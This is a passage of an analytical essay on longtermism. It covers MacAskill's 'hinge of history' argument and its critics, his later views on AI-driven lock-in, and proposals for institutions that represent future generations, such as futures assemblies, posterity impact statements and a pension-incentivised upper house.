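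Mogensen finds the measure unclear in other ways too. MacAskill says we should judge past people's prospects by our own probabilities, yet he rates those people as less influential because of their ignorance. He also defines influence by how much good people could do, which mistaken moral beliefs do not reduce. Mogensen offers a solution, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. We would imagine that past people had tried to do the most good, use their beliefs to determine what they would have chosen, and use ours to value the result.

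He sees no such remedy for the word "investment". MacAskill's definition covers time spent recruiting altruists, so it presumably also covers money spent recruiting them, and perhaps efforts to make existing altruists more powerful. But MacAskill treats shaping a society's values through religion as direct spending, and it is hard to see why persuading people to give up torture should count as direct spending while persuading them to be altruists counts as investment. If investment were defined as any use of resources that aims at the distant future, everything a longtermist does would be investment, and no question would remain about when to give.

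Mogensen argues that even with a clear definition, the trend is not a reason to wait. The donor has to compare spending now with investing now. People in 1600 had poor opportunities to spend, but probably also poor opportunities to invest. If spending and investing have always done equal amounts of good, and that amount has risen over the centuries, the past gives no reason to expect investing to do better today.

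This is right but incomplete, because the two returns are not independent. Invested money does good when someone later spends it. If direct spending will do twice as much good per unit in a century, saving breaks even only if the saver expects half the original sum, after interest, to reach someone who will use it well. Equal returns in a period of rising influence therefore mean that savings have mostly failed to reach such people. That is easy to believe of money saved in 1600, given the four centuries of war, confiscation and changing aims that followed. Mogensen's objection depends on whether the same is true of a fund set up today, which the history of influence does not establish.

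### MacAskill's view since 2022

MacAskill last revised the working paper in July 2022 and kept its conclusion. His book *What We Owe the Future*, published a month later, gives a different impression. It compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may at some point cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists this "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson read the book as ranking roughly the next hundred years above every other period in history, and quoted its line "We hold the entire future in our hands."

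MacAskill also wrote in *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay for *The New York Times*, that we "might soon be approaching a critical juncture in the human story". None of this contradicts the paper outright, since one generation could have the power to ruin the whole future while a later one is better placed to improve it. But in the essay he calls for action now, whereas the paper recommended saving for that later generation.

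MacAskill went further in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when Rob Wiblin asked about his earlier scepticism. He contrasted the "outside view", which assumes that we live at an ordinary time and that broad trends will continue, with the "inside view", which works from the details of what is happening. He had informally compared their predictions since writing the original piece, and thought the inside view had done consistently better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He also said that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time" because spending on AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

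This is a weak answer to one of the paper's main points, that nobody has shown much skill at judging the importance of their own time. MacAskill said he wished he had kept a formal record, and he acknowledged that forecasters with the best track records do not share many of his views. His examples also concern trends over months or years, which can soon be checked, and none of them tests a prediction that values will stay fixed permanently.

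In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, MacAskill describes how values might become fixed. If one country or alliance dominated the world after the arrival of AI as capable as people, it could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies in many places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the rulers could reload the original to check that they had kept to their purpose. The rulers would not need to do all this at once, because a government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 years to gain another 40.

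MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He also thinks settlement of other star systems could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research. This removes much of his earlier reason for expecting people to stay near Earth for millennia.

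These statements revise the 2020 conclusion, at least in its practical form. MacAskill argued in 2020 that people in the coming centuries would probably be more influential than people today, and he now thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the future permanently. In the interview he described this as a change in his evidence and method, and gave no new probability for the hinge of history claim. That claim also requires more than a decisive century. Even if a third of the uncertainty about the future disappears by 2100, donors can influence only the part of that third that they can predict and change.

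In the paper, MacAskill had dismissed the case for lock-in as informal argument, without data or trends behind it. Recent AI progress has provided some of both. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that models were already doing fairly well on benchmarks of machine-learning research, and he pointed to well-documented, very fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He thought that AI able to automate AI research was in sight. Benchmarks are narrower than real research, but this evidence supports the first step of the argument, that AI will take over AI research. The later steps, from faster research to one group's dominance and from dominance to permanent values, still rest on informal argument.

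If research does speed up, growing knowledge is a reason to wait years rather than centuries. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. A donor who waited 200 years for better information would be too late to influence those decisions.

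MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the shorter delay in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note. They compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to learn and build up resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times larger. But a later date also gives governments and other donors time to act, which leaves less for any one donor to do, much as Shulman argued in 2019.

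The note concludes that people who can start work on preventing an AI takeover right away probably have the most influence if automation comes early, and that funders have more influence if it comes somewhat later, because large sums take time to spend well. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

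## Proposals to make governments act for future generations, 2019 to 2026

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2020), John and MacAskill argue that longtermists should try to change how governments make decisions. They cite governments' combined spending of over $25 trillion a year, which is far more than even a very patient philanthropist controls. Elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and people not yet born cannot vote them out.

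*Institutions for future generations* (John 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed 33 institutions and policies that might help governments act for future generations, and asked readers for more. They ranged from modest ideas, such as a think tank inside government, to radical ones, such as a Court of Generations, in which the US Supreme Court and a citizen from each state would judge whether the present generation was endangering later ones. John planned to assess how much each idea would improve the very long run, how feasible it was, how easily people with short-term aims could take it over, and whether it could serve as a symbol for a wider movement.

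The 2020 paper develops four of these ideas. It became a chapter of *The Long View* (2021), a collection that Natalie Cargill and John edited.

### Why governments neglect the future

John and MacAskill sort the causes of political short-termism into knowledge, motivation and institutions. Governments know less about a policy's effects in 50 years than about its effects next year, so giving the distant effects less weight is partly rational. But politicians also make mistakes, such as assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that in 2020 some politicians may have expected the new coronavirus to behave like SARS and MERS, when they could have judged it by its own rate of spread and death rate.

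Even people who know the facts may lack the motivation to act for future generations. Politicians are impatient, like everyone else, and they care most about their families, friends and communities, nearly all of whom are alive today.

Political institutions can keep even a well-informed politician who cares about the future from acting on that concern. Anyone who wants to be re-elected has a reason to choose policies whose benefits voters will see before the election and whose costs will come after it. Official estimates of a law's cost often cover only a few years, so politicians can easily delay costs until after that period. Voters also have reason to distrust long-term promises, because the next government can break them.

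A reform that deals with only one of these causes may achieve little. For example, better forecasts will not help if ministers expect to lose office by acting on them.

### Research bodies inside government

John and MacAskill propose public research institutes to improve knowledge by tracking long-term trends, analysing the effects of policies and summarising existing research for legislators. The institutes would set their own agendas, and professional associations rather than politicians could choose the researchers. The legislature might have to read and respond to their reports.

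The main precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports "useful" to "very useful", and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. This is good evidence that legislators will use research from such a body, but it does not show that the research made Congress look further ahead. Congress abolished the office in 1995 even though staff had found its reports useful.

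John and MacAskill also cite Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which they say has made the civil service more receptive to warnings about unlikely disasters. But the centre is not independent in the way they recommend. It is part of the Prime Minister's Office, according to *Medium Investigation*, a review of democratic and institutional reforms by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Officials may listen to the centre because it is close to power.

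Some readers asked why governments could not just pay academics to do this work. John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, but lack a small, trusted body to condense it. An official institute would also have more public standing, so ignoring it would be more embarrassing. Others worried that vested interests would capture the institutes. John proposed selecting the researchers through professional associations or by lottery, and replacing the leaders often. That would weaken the influence of politicians and industry, but professional associations have their own interests.

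### Futures assemblies

A futures assembly would be a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens, selected by lot, with a mandate to represent future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's. They would choose their own topics and question experts, but their advice would not bind the government.

The design mainly addresses institutional causes. Members don't face elections, rely on donors or answer to a party. John and MacAskill also cite experiments in which deliberation among ordinary citizens reduced polarisation. Their best-known example is Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016. Its deliberations shaped the country's Climate Action Plan and led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion.

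The Irish case shows that a government will sometimes act on such advice, even on a very divisive question. It is much weaker evidence on whether members would put distant generations first, since nobody had asked the Irish members to. When readers raised this, John replied that most people already care somewhat about the future, and that the assembly was meant to remove obstacles to acting on that concern, not to make them care more. He added that members can expect to live well beyond the next election. A critic pointed out that this gives them a reason to care about their own old age, not about people born after they die.

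John later cited a study in which researchers asked parents to vote on behalf of their children, and a sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one. An explicit mandate can evidently change how people vote. But the effect may not carry over to a futures assembly, whose members would be acting for strangers rather than for children they know and love.

### Posterity impact statements

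The third proposal would require a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The bill's sponsors would have to research those effects, publish their findings and say how they would reduce any harm. John and MacAskill model the idea on environmental impact assessments and a British bill that would make public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead.

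The statements would improve knowledge and change incentives. Under "soft" liability, the only penalty for a harmful bill is embarrassment, since opponents can quote the statement. Under "hard" liability, there is a formal penalty. For example, legislators might have to pay an insurance premium that covers the expected damage, with any expected benefits counting in their favour.

Under John and MacAskill's rule, assessors could not discount harm merely because it lies in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion of damage in 200 years counts as about $2.7 million today. Under the rule, it would count in full unless there was some reason to think it less likely to happen.

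Opponents of building projects often use environmental assessments to delay them, and posterity statements would be easier to abuse because nobody can check a forecast about the next century. John called this the trickiest objection. He suggested that an independent research institute could write the statements, but was unsure how to stop parties from using them for obstruction. Hard liability makes the problem worse, since a premium based on very uncertain forecasts would give the forecasters great power over legislation.

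### An upper house for future generations

John and MacAskill think that governments could adopt the proposals above right away, because none of them takes much power from anyone. They are more cautious about strong institutions because of what happened in Israel and Hungary, whose commissioners for future generations lasted only from 2001 to 2006 and from 2008 to 2012. Founders Pledge reproduces a 2018 list of official bodies for future generations in six countries:

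| Country | Years | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | from 1993 | research and advice |
| Israel | 2001–2006 | advice; proposing and vetoing legislation |
| Scotland | from 2005 | research and advice |
| Hungary | 2008–2012 | advice; investigating complaints; legal enforcement |
| Singapore | from 2009 | research and advice |
| Wales | from 2016 | advice; binding recommendations |

The two bodies that closed had unusually strong powers, which fits John and MacAskill's explanation. But six cases are very few, and the Office of Technology Assessment also closed, although it had no formal powers.

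For the coming decades and centuries, John and MacAskill suggest something much stronger, an upper house of the legislature devoted entirely to future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it, so each would have a veto. A constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people. The incentives would work as follows:

1. A lottery selects the members from among eligible voters, perhaps with some places for experts. An age limit makes it likely that they will live to collect their pensions.
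2. The house and an independent research body agree on concrete measures of long-term success. Members have to justify their bills by these measures.
3. Some decades later, members receive larger or smaller pensions depending on how well they did. Either the agreed measures or the judgement of the house then in office could decide this.
4. If the later house decides, a still later house will set that house's pensions in turn. It therefore has a reason to judge its predecessors as its own successors would wish.

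Suppose that houses sit in 2040, 2070 and 2100. Members of the 2040 house want to please the 2070 house, which wants to please the 2100 house, so the 2040 members have a reason to consider what people in 2100 will think. Fixed measures would make it harder for a later house to be unfair, but they would not create this chain of incentives, and members would be tempted to choose measures that were easy to meet.

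A reader of *Institutions for Future Generations* had proposed a related scheme in 2019. Every citizen would receive a security that paid out in 2119, according to how well people at that time rated the past century. Another reader asked what would stop someone from selling the security just before doing something harmful. John worried that people would need great faith that the scheme would last 100 years. Each member of the pension chain has to trust it for only a few decades.

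### What happens if one house is short-termist?

Suppose the house of 2070 cares only about the next few years and cuts the pensions of the 2040 members because their policies were expensive. If nobody expected this, the damage is limited, because the 2040 policies have already taken effect and the house of 2100 can punish the 2070 members both for their own policies and for judging their predecessors badly.

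A short-termist house does more damage if members of earlier houses foresee it, because it can then corrupt every house before it. If the members of 2040 expect the house of 2070 to reward short-term policies, their pensions give them a reason to adopt such policies. Members of any earlier house who foresee this have the same reason.

John's later paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, studies these chains in more detail. If everyone knows which house will be the last, each house must be confident that the last one will judge fairly without being paid to. John thinks this is possible, since jurors do it. If nobody knows which house will be last, fair judgement can continue indefinitely, but so can a corrupt arrangement in which each house pays its predecessors generously whatever they did and expects the same from its successors.

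An appendix by the economist Charlotte Siegmann sets out when money is enough to keep the houses honest. Let γ be the value a member places on giving $1 to a predecessor, compared with receiving $1 now. Let δ be the fraction of a bonus's value that a 30-year wait removes, because members are impatient, may die or may see the scheme abolished. To stop a member from approving an undeserved bonus *B*, the member's own bonus for honest judgement must be at least

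γ*B*/(1 − δ).

The next house must be willing to withhold that bonus from a dishonest judge, so its own members must again have γ/(1 − δ) times as much at stake. The sums needed become smaller along the chain if γ < 1 − δ, but if γ is larger, they grow without limit and the scheme fails.

At a combined discount rate of 3% a year, $1 due in 30 years is worth about 40 cents today, so members must value a dollar going to their predecessors at less than 40 cents. At 5% a year, the limit is about 23 cents. Most people value a stranger's money far less than their own, but the condition might fail if members saw their predecessors as political allies.

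Siegmann's condition shows only that honest judgement can last. John expects houses to settle on long-term aims because that is their official job, and because the public would abolish a house that ignored it. The second reason is doubtful. If voters are as short-termist as he and MacAskill believe, they may be quicker to abolish a house that makes them make sacrifices for benefits they will never see.

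John's later paper applies the pension scheme to an advisory assembly instead of a house with a veto. The assembly would have about 100 to 600 members, serving terms of three to five years. He thinks a body with few formal powers is more likely to survive, which matters because members will value a future bonus only if they expect the scheme to last.

### Can these reforms affect the very long run?

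John thinks the scheme might lead politicians to consider the next hundred to thousand years but is very unlikely to make them consider the next million. This is a serious limitation, because the case for longtermism depends largely on the enormous number of people who may live in that longer period. He replies that people in 1,000 years and in a million years will share many interests, including human survival, knowledge and a healthy environment. He accepts that the scheme will probably do little for the more distant generations where their interests differ.

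Critics have also asked whether longtermist institutions would do more for the distant future than better institutions in general. A reform's short-run effects are easier to assess, and a good institution may last a long time anyway. Founders Pledge thought reforms aimed at the future were probably more valuable, but was only 68% confident. It noted that most of the proposals had no strong way to hold politicians to their duties, and advised donors to fund research and small trials before attempting lasting changes. By its calculation, if one reform's benefits grow by 4% a year and another's grow by 4.5% but start ten years later, the second overtakes the first after 92 years. This is a good reason to wait only if research can identify the better reform.

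Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, distinguish "medium longtermism", which looks a few thousand years ahead, from "full longtermism", which looks millions or billions of years ahead. They think institutions that represent future people have a reasonable chance of helping over the medium term. Full longtermism needs more contested assumptions. For example, if it relies on preventing extinction, the risk of extinction must later fall to a very low level, as it does on the Time of Perils view.

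They also argue that longtermism may be easier to defend for institutions than for individuals. One person's donation may have only a tiny chance of changing the distant future, but a government has a much better chance. It also seems wrong to ask people to treat their families like strangers, whereas we already expect legislators to set personal ties aside.

Legitimacy is a harder problem. On common theories, a government has the right to rule only if the people it governs consent or if it follows fair democratic procedures. One reply is that future people deserve representation too, because today's laws affect them. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman answers that present governments do not rule future people, because future people can repeal those laws. This dispute matters most for the upper house, where unelected citizens could block the elected majority on behalf of people who cannot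 say what they want. An advisory assembly largely avoids the problem.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter. They consider a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

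With a world population below nine billion, such a catastrophe would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation. US agencies put a dollar value on saving a life. At $7 million, the lowest figure Shulman and Thornley use, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits to them alone exceed its cost.

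The weakest part of this calculation is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which is the authors' judgement. On their other assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the total risk, which they estimate at about 1.85% over the decade. They consider their assumptions cautious and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely.

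Shulman and Thornley say longtermists should ask governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they argue would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future lives. That policy could justify cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject it. If citizens are willing to pay something extra for humanity's distant future, governments could also build refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster.

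This weakens the case for an upper house, since governments could do much of what longtermists want without giving future people any formal power. John and MacAskill's diagnosis could explain why governments have not already spent this money, even though living voters would gain more than they paid: taxpayers notice the cost at once but not the disasters it prevents. Research institutes and assemblies might therefore be useful even to people who care only about the present generation. Cost-benefit analysis is less useful when present and future interests conflict, as they do over damage that will begin after everyone alive today has died.

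### Comparable institutions in 2025 and 2026

The British bill that John and MacAskill cite as a precedent has not become law. Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, introduced it before they wrote their paper. It would have required impact assessments and created a Commission for Future Generations. A later version passed the House of Lords with cross-party support (Big Issue, *Future Generations Bill passes final stage in House of Lords*) and reached the Commons in February 2022 (UK Parliament, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2022). Bird introduced it again in the next session, but Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* page lists it as no longer under consideration. For the 2025–26 session, Westminster Brief lists a different Bird bill, to create a Ministry for Poverty Prevention.

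Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under an act of 2015. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations but can refuse if they have a good reason, so the recommendations are not strictly binding. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) covers health, climate, culture, the economy, food and AI. The commissioner, Derek Walker, has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales. Before an announcement about the M4 motorway, he also warned the government not to "take Wales backwards". These interventions do not show how often ministers change their decisions in response.

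The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, which is not legally binding. That December, the European Commission gained a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, whose tasks included preparing a strategy on the subject. The German-speaking community of Belgium created a permanent citizens' assembly in 2019, and Paris followed in 2021. Both assemblies have general mandates and lack the specific duty to represent future generations that defines a futures assembly.
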